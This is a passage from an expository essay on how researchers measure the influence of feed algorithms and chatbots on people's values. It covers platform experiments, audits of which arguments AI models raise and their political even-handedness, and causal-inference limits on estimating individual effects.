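In an experiment in India, real users received something close to Carroll and colleagues' random recommender. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a video and image platform similar to TikTok, which the study calls TipTop. From February to the end of 2023, the platform replaced personalized recommendations with random ones for two million users, while six million others kept the usual algorithm. Most of the analysis covers about 232,000 active users of the Hindi version.

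Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, especially those attacking India's Muslim minority. In the first month, people with the random feed saw 27 percent fewer of them. The change depended on what people had watched before. Those who had seen the most toxic content saw about half as much as their counterparts in the control group. Those who had seen the least saw 13 toxic posts instead of 10, because the algorithm had been filtering some out.

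The number of toxic posts people shared fell by only 20 percent, because they became 18 percent more likely to share each one they saw. In a survey of more than 8,000 users after the experiment, the two groups' political attitudes were indistinguishable, and Kalra could rule out differences as small as five percentage points. Kalra concludes that people's online behavior mostly follows tastes they already have, and explains the results with a model in which those tastes are fixed.

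That model assumes an answer to the question Carroll and colleagues asked. The people who received the random feed had already used the algorithm, and a taste that the algorithm had helped create would look as fixed as one they had always had. The experiment shows that several months of random posts did not detectably change political attitudes, but it doesn't show how those attitudes would have developed if people had received random posts from the day they joined.

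The TipTop experiment also shows a practical problem with using random recommendations as a baseline. People with the random feed spent 35 percent less time on TipTop, and the most affected users spent more time on other platforms. Comparing them with the control group therefore mixes the effect of the algorithm's selection with the effects of less time on TipTop and, for some, more time elsewhere. The random feed also still reflected what the algorithm had learned about users in general, because TipTop produced it by replacing each person's estimated tastes with random values centered on the average user's, so it wasn't a neutral sample of everything on the platform.

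### Chronological feeds on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram

More studies have used a chronological feed as the comparison, which shows posts from accounts a person follows with the newest first. When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen 1 percent of its users on the old chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared what this group saw with what a sample of other users saw. They defined amplification as

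amplification = (share of the ranked group reached) / (share of the chronological group reached) − 1.

If a party's tweets reach 6 percent of people with the ranked feed and 4 percent of people with the chronological one, their amplification is 50 percent.

Huszár and colleagues studied tweets by legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020 and found that the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party in six of the countries. In Canada, for example, it amplified the Conservatives by 167 percent and the Liberals by 43 percent. They found no sign that it favored the far left or far right over moderates. These results concern only exposure. The chronological group also saw tweets from people whose own feeds were ranked, which probably made the measured differences too small.

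The best-known study of effects on attitudes took place during the 2020 US election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that the share of Facebook content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

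The researchers concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects", as Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) reports. That depends on what counts as modest. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023) had predicted effects of at most 0.02 standard deviations, too small for the experiment to detect reliably. An analysis that did not weight participants to match the wider population did find one effect, which was that people with chronological feeds knew slightly less about the news, by 0.035 standard deviations. They had also spent 21 percent less time on Facebook, so they may simply have seen less news.

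Meta was changing the algorithm during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to reduce the spread of misinformation. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues therefore compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that limited misinformation more than usual. Facebook has changed again since then, with Meta ending third-party fact-checking in the United States in 2025 (University of Technology Sydney, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, 2026).

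### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues' participants had been using the algorithm before the experiment took it away. To find out whether adding an algorithm has the opposite effect to removing one, researchers also need people who start without it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could recruit both kinds because X (formerly Twitter) lets its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Of the 4,965 Americans who completed the study in 2023, 76 percent had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers, without any involvement from X, randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

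Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off had no detectable effect. The averages for the four groups show the pattern:

| Feed before the study | Feed during the study | Priority given to issues Republicans stress | Consider investigations of Trump unacceptable | Hold anti-Zelensky views |
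|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Among people who switched the algorithm off, the index rose by 0.017, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, calculated from the reported p-value. The index would have fallen by about 0.12 if switching off had undone the effect of switching on, so a full reversal within seven weeks is very unlikely for this group. If the effects were symmetrical, the estimates for switching on and switching off should add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, with a margin of error of about 0.10, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

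Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of it. X's algorithm favored conservative content and showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organizations than the chronological feed did. Among people who had started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who did not. Once someone follows an activist, that activist's posts also appear in her chronological feed.

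The researchers checked this for some participants with a browser extension that recorded both their algorithmic and chronological feeds, whichever one they were using. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off at that point would not have given its users their old feed back.

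But nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off. Commentary from Queensland University of Technology (QUT) describes the new following patterns as lasting even after people switched back. The evidence for this comes from two different groups, one that had just started using the algorithm and another that had used it for an unknown time and didn't change whom they followed when they stopped. People who had chosen the chronological feed, which was not the default, may also react differently to political content. Gauthier and colleagues found that differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't explain the asymmetry, but they acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control might. A direct test would turn the algorithm on for a group of people and then, after some weeks, turn it off for a random half of them.

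The result on X may also help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook and Instagram. Their experiment had enough participants that it would probably have detected an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. One possible explanation is that earlier use of the algorithm had lasting effects. Another is that X is far more political. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded were political, while Iyer reports that posts linking to political news made up 3.9 percent of what American adults saw on Facebook. The two definitions of political content differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

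On X, party identification and affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters, didn't change in either direction. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such deeper identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. But affective polarization can shift faster under a stronger treatment. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility up or down in people's X feeds, which influenced how those people felt about the other side. That design also tests for steering more directly than switching a whole algorithm on or off, because it varied what the feed prioritized.

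### What removal leaves behind

Experiments that take an algorithm away often start with people whom it may already have changed. The whole induced shift since they joined has two parts:

V(on) − V(never on) = [V(on) − V(on, then off)] + [V(on, then off) − V(never on)].

A removal experiment estimates only the first bracket. The second is the shift that remains after the algorithm is removed. Suppose a feed raises a user's agreement with a policy from 3 to 5, and it stays at 5 when she switches to a chronological feed. The removal experiment would estimate an effect of 0, although the original feed shifted her agreement by 2 points.

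| Study | Comparison | Had the people in the comparison group used the algorithm before? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Random recommendations | No (simulated) | Simulated preferences |
| Huszár and colleagues | Chronological feed | No | Exposure |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed | Yes | Exposure, behavior and attitudes |
| Kalra | Random posts | Yes | Exposure, behavior and attitudes |
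| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | Chronological feed | Yes | Exposure, behavior and attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | Chronological feed | Not immediately before the study | Exposure, behavior and attitudes |

None of these studies measured values. Gauthier and colleagues asked people to rank policy areas, but someone can rank crime higher because she has seen more posts about it, without caring more about security in general.

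Removal is still the right comparison for some purposes. A regulator who wants to know what would happen if platforms had to switch off personalization tomorrow needs the first bracket, since users would keep their current tastes and followed accounts. But removal doesn't show what people would have come to think without the algorithm.

That requires a comparison group that has never used the algorithmic feed. Even the people on X who started with the chronological feed may not qualify, because the algorithmic feed was the default and many of them had probably seen it before. Twitter's 1 percent came much closer. Surveys of that group's attitudes and values over the years would have been a better guide to the second bracket than any experiment that switches an algorithm off, but Huszár and colleagues had data only on what people saw.

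Deactivating people's accounts removes more than changing their feeds does, because they lose posts from friends and other accounts they follow as well as the algorithm's selection. Gauthier and colleagues note that when people deactivated Facebook in a 2018 experiment, their political polarization fell. Similar experiments on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election suggested a drop in support for Trump, but the effect did not reach the threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation can still leave people with whatever they had already learned or come to believe.

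The same problem would affect a trial that asked regular chatbot users to stop. Suppose Ana talks to her chatbot about giving for a year and then stops using it. By then, she may subscribe to a charity's newsletter and have friends she met through volunteering, who would keep influencing her along with the newsletter, much as the followed accounts did on X. If her concern for strangers stayed the same after she stopped, the chatbot might still have contributed to it. To estimate the chatbot's full effect, researchers would have to recruit people who had not yet started using one and randomly assign some of them to wait.

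## Auditing which arguments an AI puts forward

A recommender can steer people through the posts it selects, and a chatbot can do so through the arguments it raises. Researchers can measure which arguments a chatbot raises by auditing it, which means asking it many questions, or sampling its real conversations, and analyzing its answers. An audit needs no control group and can cover hundreds of topics, but it doesn't measure how the answers affect people.

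### How true statements can steer

Even if everything Ana's chatbot tells her is true and relevant, it can influence her through which considerations it raises, the order it raises them in, and how long and how well it argues for each. Checking its facts would not reveal this influence. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes this point about politics, where one-sided framing or selective evidence can slant a response even if every fact in it is correct.

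To measure selection, an auditor needs an argument pool, which is a reference list of the considerations that bear on a question. An auditor might draw up this one for Ana's question:

| For giving more to strangers | For putting family first |
|---|---|
| A stranger's hunger matters as much as a relative's | Ana has made promises to her brother |
| Money goes further in a poor country | Her parents rely on her money |
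| Being born in a rich country is luck | Her parents made sacrifices to raise her |
| Few other people help these strangers | Special care is part of being a daughter and sister |
| Her family could manage with less | She knows what her family needs |
| Rich countries helped to cause the poverty | Some aid does little good |

Suppose the chatbot raises the first five considerations on the left and the first two on the right. A side's coverage is the share of its considerations that the chatbot raised, and the imbalance is the difference between the two sides:

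imbalance = 5/6 − 2/6 = 0.83 − 0.33 = 0.50, or 50 percentage points.

Coverage is the same for a passing mention and a long explanation, so the auditor also counts words. If the chatbot spends 400 words on strangers and 100 on family, strangers get 80 percent of the words. The auditor can measure order by comparing the average position of each side's considerations. If the considerations about strangers come first, second, fourth, fifth and sixth, their average position is 3.6, while the two about family, in third and seventh place, average 5. Over many conversations, the auditor can also count how often each side comes first.

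The quality of the arguments is harder to measure. People who hold a view are best placed to judge how well the chatbot has presented it. People who put family first would rate its case for doing so, and people who weigh strangers equally would rate its case for that view. Since one group may rate more harshly than the other, each should also rate a passage by a committed advocate of its own view. The auditor can then compare how far the chatbot's ratings fall below the advocate's on each side.

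### Someone has to draw up the pool

Another auditor might draw up the pool differently. Three considerations on the left (money goes further, few others help, her family could manage) all suggest that a donation would do more good abroad, so this auditor might count them as one. On the right, the auditor might merge the point about the parents' sacrifices with the one about special care, and combine the last two into a single point about Ana's uncertainty about what her donation will do. Other auditors might think the original pool left out good arguments or included bad ones.

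| Pool | Raised for strangers | Raised for family | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 6 (83%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 50 points |
| Overlapping considerations merged | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 25 points |
| Four more for strangers, two fewer for family | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 points |
| Four more for family | 5 of 6 (83%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 63 points |

The conversation is the same in every row. Counting only the considerations the chatbot raised doesn't solve the problem, because the share that favors strangers still depends on whether some are merged. It is five of seven (71 percent) before merging and three of five (60 percent) after. Calling either figure unbalanced also assumes that an even split would have been right.

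The pool of arguments is therefore also a baseline that someone must choose. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true political neutrality is impossible and offers eight techniques for approximating it. An auditor can make the choice of pool less arbitrary by having people with opposing views agree on it, much as experts check the briefing materials for deliberative polls. The auditor can also report the imbalance measured against each of several pools.

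Real audits face the same difficulty. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reexamined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had listed what a good analysis should include. On 100 of the dilemmas, answers by three leading models earned 68 to 72 percent of the available score. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write such lists themselves, they captured 84 to 89 percent of what the philosophers had listed. The models could therefore identify many considerations that they left out of their answers.

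Zhu and Lazar argue that such omissions don't show incompetence, since a good analysis need not mention everything. That is a reasonable defense of the models' moral reasoning, but the lower scores are more relevant to influence, because Ana sees only the chatbot's answer and not the list it could have written.

The wording of the lists also affected the scores. Zhu and Lazar judged that 44 percent of the philosophers' entries broke the benchmark's rule that entries should be general. Rewriting those entries raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, although the answers had not changed.

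The philosophers' lists were also incomplete. Zhu and Lazar compared them with lists by 11 models on 100 dilemmas, chosen because the philosophers seemed to have included the most considerations that the models lacked. Even so, they counted 5,748 cases where only the model had listed a consideration and 2,542 where only the philosopher had. The exact figures deserve some caution because GPT-5.4 helped decide which considerations were unique, and its own lists had the highest ratio of model-only to philosopher-only considerations, at more than four to one. But an auditor using only the philosophers' lists would have given the models no credit for the extra considerations they listed.

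### Audits of moral advice

Tests of moral competence often don't examine how an AI selects which considerations to raise. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that they typically present dilemmas with the morally relevant features already highlighted, and then focus on the verdict. But someone who asks for advice usually describes a messy situation, and the adviser has to pick out what matters.

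Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the reasons that models and people give. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgments by other users. They had ten models judge each dilemma as many times as people had, giving a reason each time. They sorted the reasons into 60 categories, which they call values. However, a reason given in one case is more like an entry in an argument pool than a general priority.

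The models' ten most common categories made up 81.6 percent of everything they mentioned, while people's top ten made up 35.2 percent. Nine categories were on both lists, so the models mostly raised considerations that people also raise often, but relied on them more heavily. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. The gap in variety was widest on the dilemmas that people disagreed about, where advice probably matters most.

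The human baseline here is a crowd of commenters, each of whom probably also draws on a few favorite considerations, so asking a chatbot may not give Ana a narrower view than asking one friend would. But millions of people who would have asked different friends may ask the same few chatbots and all hear about autonomy first. The commenters also all used one forum, and an auditor who compared the models with Ana's relatives might find other considerations missing from the models' answers.

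### IssueBench

An audit can avoid argument pools by measuring only which side a text favors. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) does this for writing assistance. Its 2.49 million prompts combine 212 political issues with 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", both taken from real users' requests. Each issue appears in neutral, positive and negative forms, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad".

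In November 2024, Röttger and colleagues tested eight models using 1,000 of the templates. One of them, Llama-3.1 70B, also classified every response on a five-point scale from entirely in favor to entirely against, with neutral or ambivalent in the middle. It sometimes confused "entirely" with "mostly" but almost never mistook one side for the other. The researchers counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral prompts fell at the same point on the scale.

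Every model had a default stance on more than 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212. It was in favor on 67 of these, against on 44, and neutral on 69, including the ethics of abortion. Some consistent stances are desirable, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies. But GPT-4o-mini also consistently wrote in favor of gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans. On 20 issues for which Röttger and colleagues had data on American voters, all the models were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The voters were volunteers on a website, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

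The eight models' stances were very similar. The least similar pair scored 0.02 on average on a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1. If chatbots also select much the same considerations, experiments that compare them with one another, such as Rahman and colleagues', can't reveal the effect of that selection. To measure that effect, researchers have to change the selection deliberately.

Measuring stance doesn't require choosing a pool, but it does require choosing a baseline, because someone has to decide which issues call for a position in the middle of the scale. It also captures little about the arguments used. Two essays in favor of foreign aid would get the same score even if one appealed to compassion and the other to national security, though they might engage different values in their readers.

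### Even-handedness tests by AI companies

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests that take opposite sides of the same topic, such as arguing for Democratic or Republican healthcare policy. It reports results for 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly in American politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. A pair counted as even-handed if both responses were similarly helpful, deep and well supported.

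| Model | Even-handedness, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Scores remained high in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3 percent, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Both Mythos scores are from tests without the standing instructions that Claude has on Anthropic's website. The gain came from requests to convince the user of a position and requests for humorous stories that argue for one.

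This test mainly measures whether a model can argue either side equally well when asked to, but Ana asked an open question. A chatbot could write equally good essays arguing for strangers and for family, and still answer her with five considerations for strangers and two for family. The test includes some requests for analysis or opinions, but its main score averages over all task types. The test also covers only single responses, while Ana's chatbot selected considerations over a whole conversation.

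The choice of grader also affects the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar test. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, when one response merely acknowledged that the issue was complex or when one side got noticeably better arguments and evidence. Graders with high overall agreement can therefore still disagree about the kind of imbalance that matters most for steering.

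Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support. People who hold each view could test this directly by rating Claude's descriptions, but the published scores come from AI graders.

Auditors also disagree about what counts as bias. Anthropic separately measures how often a response acknowledges opposing perspectives, and treats a higher rate as a sign that the model considers counterarguments. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46 percent of its responses. *IssueBench* can count the same behavior as a subtle distortion. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write positively about each of 212 issues, it usually added some drawbacks on 77 of them, giving users perspectives they had not requested.

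### Different arguments for different users

An AI can appear balanced on average while giving each user a one-sided selection. Suppose half the people with Ana's question tell the chatbot they lean towards strangers, and hear five considerations for strangers and two for family. The other half say they lean towards family and hear the reverse. With the original pool, the average imbalance is zero, but every user gets an imbalance of 50 points in favor of the view they already held.

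An auditor can detect this by checking whether the direction of the imbalance depends on what users say about themselves. The average size of the imbalance, ignoring direction, is 50 points here, but this measure is less reliable because chance alone would make it greater than zero.

Real conversations vary in this way. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used Claude models to analyze 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025 in which Claude's answers depended more on judgment than on facts. It identified 3,307 "values", meaning considerations that appeared to guide Claude's responses. A few were common across tasks, and the most common, helpfulness, appeared in 23.4 percent of the conversations. Others depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events.

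The values Claude expressed also depended on the user's. When users expressed a value such as authenticity, Claude often expressed it too, while it tended to counter deception with honesty. It strongly resisted the user's values in only 3 percent of conversations. However, it is hard to tell whether Claude was mirroring users or raising values relevant to their questions. Someone who mentions authenticity has probably asked a question to which it is relevant, and a human adviser would bring it up too. To distinguish these explanations, auditors would have to ask the same question many times and change only what the user says about herself.

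OpenAI's test comes closer to this. It has about 500 prompts, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from a charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. The GPT-5 thinking model graded the responses for five kinds of bias, including "asymmetric coverage" (emphasizing one legitimate perspective or omitting others when the user hasn't asked for a single side). Under OpenAI's standard, a model may adopt the user's tone, but its coverage should not depend on the slant of the question.

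OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts increased bias the most. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common forms of bias. Bias scores for the GPT-5 models were about 30 percent lower than for earlier models, whose worst score was 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate in political conversations must be higher.

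The five versions of a topic aren't always the same question, though. On family values, the neutral version is whether young mothers are happy, while a conservative version is why the media opposes having children young. Fair answers to the two would raise different considerations. An audit of whether an AI selects arguments to suit the user would need versions that differ only in the user's stated views.

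Users may also get different answers depending on how they tell a story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the point of view from which a dilemma was told, or whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, systematically changed whom models blamed, even without new moral evidence. The changes were concentrated in borderline cases. Ana and her brother might therefore get different advice about the same donation, and auditors who tested only one version of their question would miss the difference.

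### From selection to effect

We can't tell from an imbalance of 50 points how far the chatbot moved Ana, or in which direction. She may have already heard all five considerations about strangers, and a reminder of her promises to her brother might settle the matter. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, even traces of a chatbot's wording in people's advice didn't predict whose values shifted.

*IssueBench* found that models lean towards the positions of American Democrats. Luettgau and colleagues' British participants moved in a progressive direction after researching issues with a chatbot, but those who used a search engine moved about as far. Without that comparison, someone who had audited the chatbot might have attributed the whole shift to its slant.

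Researchers can test whether the patterns an audit finds affect people's values by randomizing which arguments people hear. The simplest test for steering would randomly assign people to one of two chatbots, one that raises five considerations in favor of strangers and two in favor of family, and one that does the opposite, and then compare the groups. Researchers could also keep the considerations the same and vary the length or quality of the arguments.

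In a more detailed design, the computer would decide separately for each of the 12 considerations, with a probability of one half, whether the chatbot brings it up. The average difference between people assigned to hear consideration i and people assigned not to hear it is its effect, bᵢ. If an audit shows that an ordinary chatbot raises it with probability pᵢ, the predicted shift relative to a random selection is

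predicted shift = Σ bᵢ × (pᵢ − ½).

Suppose each consideration for strangers raises people's rating of strangers' welfare by 0.1 points and each one for family lowers it by 0.1. A chatbot that always presents the same five considerations for strangers and two for family, and never the others, would shift the rating by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 points towards strangers. The 0.1 comes from the family considerations it omits. Now suppose the two family considerations it presents each lower the rating by 0.3 and the other four family considerations have no effect. The predicted shift becomes 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the same selection, with the same imbalance of 50 points, would move people slightly towards family.

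Such an experiment would not need a huge sample, because every participant helps to estimate all 12 effects. With 1,000 people and a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of each effect would be about 0.05 points, so an effect of 0.1 points would be barely detectable.

The formula assumes that the effects add up, but a second argument may have less effect after a similar first one, or more if it answers an obvious objection. Participants may also bring up considerations that the computer had excluded, but researchers should still compare people by what the computer assigned. The pool limits this design as it limits audits, because an experiment can't estimate the effect of an argument that isn't in the pool.

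Personalized selection needs a different comparison. Researchers could give each participant either the considerations the AI selected for her or those it selected for someone with the opposite view. If the AI mostly reinforces what people already think, participants who get their own selection should end up further apart in their views than those who get the other selection.

The experiments with biased writing assistants randomized the overall direction of the suggestions, so they show that selection and framing together can change attitudes. To learn which arguments were responsible, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. They could randomize what a chatbot emphasizes using Russo and colleagues' method for broadening models' advice, which samples a set of considerations that people often raise on a topic and instructs the model to reason from them. Russo and colleagues found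 that the method brought the models' judgments closer to people's.

### Telling users about an AI's values

If an AI's selection of arguments does steer people, a company could warn its users. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with 149 people from India and the United States. Participants wrote two short texts, on topics such as a favorite food or public figure, while GPT-4o suggested continuations. Some first saw charts of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. The study measured reliance as the share of the final text that came from the AI.

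Reliance averaged about 20 percent lower in the three groups that saw the charts than in the group that did not. Only one of the three differed significantly from that group. Its members saw the charts without first answering questions about their own values, and their reliance was about 35 percent lower (0.238 compared with 0.364). Showing people how the AI's values compared with their own did not reduce reliance further.

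Even the significant result may not be due to the charts alone. The baseline group answered the questions about their own values before writing, while this group answered them afterward, so the order of the tasks could have contributed. A second group answered the questions first and then saw the same charts, which better isolates the charts' effect. Its reliance was not significantly lower than the baseline group's. The analysis also appears to treat each person's two texts as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

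Relying less on an AI's words also doesn't necessarily mean being less influenced by it. Gao and colleagues did not measure attitudes, and most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the charts. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, warnings about a biased assistant did not reduce its effect on attitudes.

Warning Ana that her chatbot leans towards strangers would not tell her the four considerations about family that the chatbot left out. Right after people use such a chatbot, researchers could randomly assign them to read a warning, the missing considerations or nothing, and compare how much of the shift in their values remains in each group.

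## Whether the unassisted course can be observed

An experiment that randomized a chatbot's arguments would show how each argument moves people on average, but not what Ana, who spent her evening with a chatbot, would have concluded with only a notebook. Thinking about the question alone the next evening wouldn't show this either, because she would already have read the chatbot's messages.

Researchers can observe the values Ana holds after using AI, V(AI), but never the values she would have come to hold without it, V(b). In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He was using the potential outcomes framework, which Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended. Doctors have the same problem when a patient takes a pill and recovers, because they can't find out how that patient would have done without it. Comparing groups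 gets around the problem only for average effects, not for the effect on a particular person.

### How many people the AI changed

Suppose 2,000 people decide whether they favor giving a tenth of one's income to strangers. Half of them, chosen at random, think alone, and 40 percent of these favor it. The other half use an AI, and 60 percent favor it. The AI changed the verdicts of at least 20 percent of the people who used it. It could have changed everyone's, if the 40 percent who would have favored giving now oppose it and the other 60 percent now favor it.

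Let a be the share of people who would favor X either way, t the share who would favor it only with the AI, and w the share who would favor it only without the AI. The rest would reject X either way. The experiment shows that

a + w = 0.4 and a + t = 0.6.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives t = w + 0.2. The share whose verdict the AI changed is therefore

t + w = 0.2 + 2w.

The experiment doesn't reveal w, but w must be between 0 and 0.4 because the people it counts are among the 40 percent who favor X unaided. The low end of the range is therefore 20 percent, and the high end is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, or 100 percent.

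| Type of person | Fewest changed | Verdicts with and without the AI are unrelated | Most changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors X either way | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Rejects X either way | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| The AI moves them towards X | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| The AI moves them away from X | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| Total changed | 20% | 52% | 100% |

All three columns produce the same experimental result. The last is a yes-or-no version of the example in which an AI reverses everyone's view.

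*Starting Small* (2024) gives the general rule, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. If a share p of people favor X unaided and a share q favor it with the AI, then w lies between the larger of 0 and p − q and the smaller of p and 1 − q. Recruiting more people would make the 40 and 60 percent figures more precise but would not narrow this range. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains that randomization provides no information about how each person's two potential outcomes are related. It also notes that w reaches the bounds only in extreme cases, so the true figure is probably between them.

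Researchers can narrow the range by adding assumptions. If the AI never moves anyone away from X, then w is 0 and the share changed is exactly 20 percent. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) mentions such assumptions for medical trials, where they mean that a treatment harms nobody, and describes them as strong and untestable. Assuming that nobody is moved away from X is doubtful for a chatbot that adapts to its users, because it may give one person reasons for X and another reasons against it. A weaker assumption is that people who would favor X unaided are at least as likely as others to favor it with the AI, which makes the share changed at most 52 percent, as in the middle column.

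Information about the participants can also narrow the range. Suppose a questionnaire given beforehand shows that half of them lean towards X. Of these people, 70 percent favor X unaided and 90 percent favor it with the AI. Among those who lean against X, the figures are 10 and 30 percent. In each half, w, the share of people the AI turned against X, is at most 10 percent, so the AI changed between 20 and 40 percent of verdicts. But the AI might instead have lowered support from 70 to 50 percent in the first half and raised it from 10 to 70 percent in the second. The overall figures would still be 40 and 60 percent, but the AI would have changed between 40 and 80 percent of verdicts. The range narrows as researchers get better at predicting people's unaided verdicts, and it would shrink to a single figure if they could predict every one.

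These calculations treat each person's unaided verdict as fixed. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14 percent of people switched sides on a typical dilemma within about a week, without any AI. If Ana could have reached either verdict that evening, the AI might have "changed" hers only in the sense that deciding by herself on a different evening would have.

### Years of reflection, weeks of data

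Ana might need years to work out what she owes to strangers, perhaps because she first has to live abroad or see her brother become independent. The longest chatbot trials discussed above lasted about a month, and a trial's length can change its result. Suppose the chatbot immediately and permanently raises her rating of strangers' welfare to 5, while thinking on her own would have brought her to 4 after a month and 5 after three years. Her induced shift is 1 point after a month and 0 after three years. A one-month trial can't distinguish a chatbot that helps people reach their own conclusions sooner from one that leads them to different conclusions. Someone who wants an AI to respect what Ana would value on reflection may object only to the second.

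Random variation is not the main obstacle to a longer trial. In Leijen and colleagues' Dutch data, the correlation between two measurements of a value was 0.54 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. The variance of people's changes is proportional to 1 minus this correlation, so a twelve-year trial that compared changes would need

(1 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 1.2

times as many people as a one-year trial to detect the same effect. If half of them dropped out, researchers would have to recruit 2.4 times as many.

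In a twelve-year study of how a chatbot affects people's values, participants who drop out may differ from those who stay, and a larger sample can't correct the resulting bias. Companies would also replace the chatbot many times during the study. If researchers kept the original, their results would describe a product that nobody else used. If they let participants update it, they would measure the combined effect of a series of chatbots and couldn't separate the effect of each one.

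### Control groups that use AI

A control group shows what happens without AI only if its members don't use it. For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for online studies, and 72 percent said they used AI frequently or daily. The paper also cites a figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users. Prolific's members may use AI more than most people, and someone who uses it daily for work may never ask it a moral question. Still, asking such people to reflect without AI for six months would require many of them to give up a habit.

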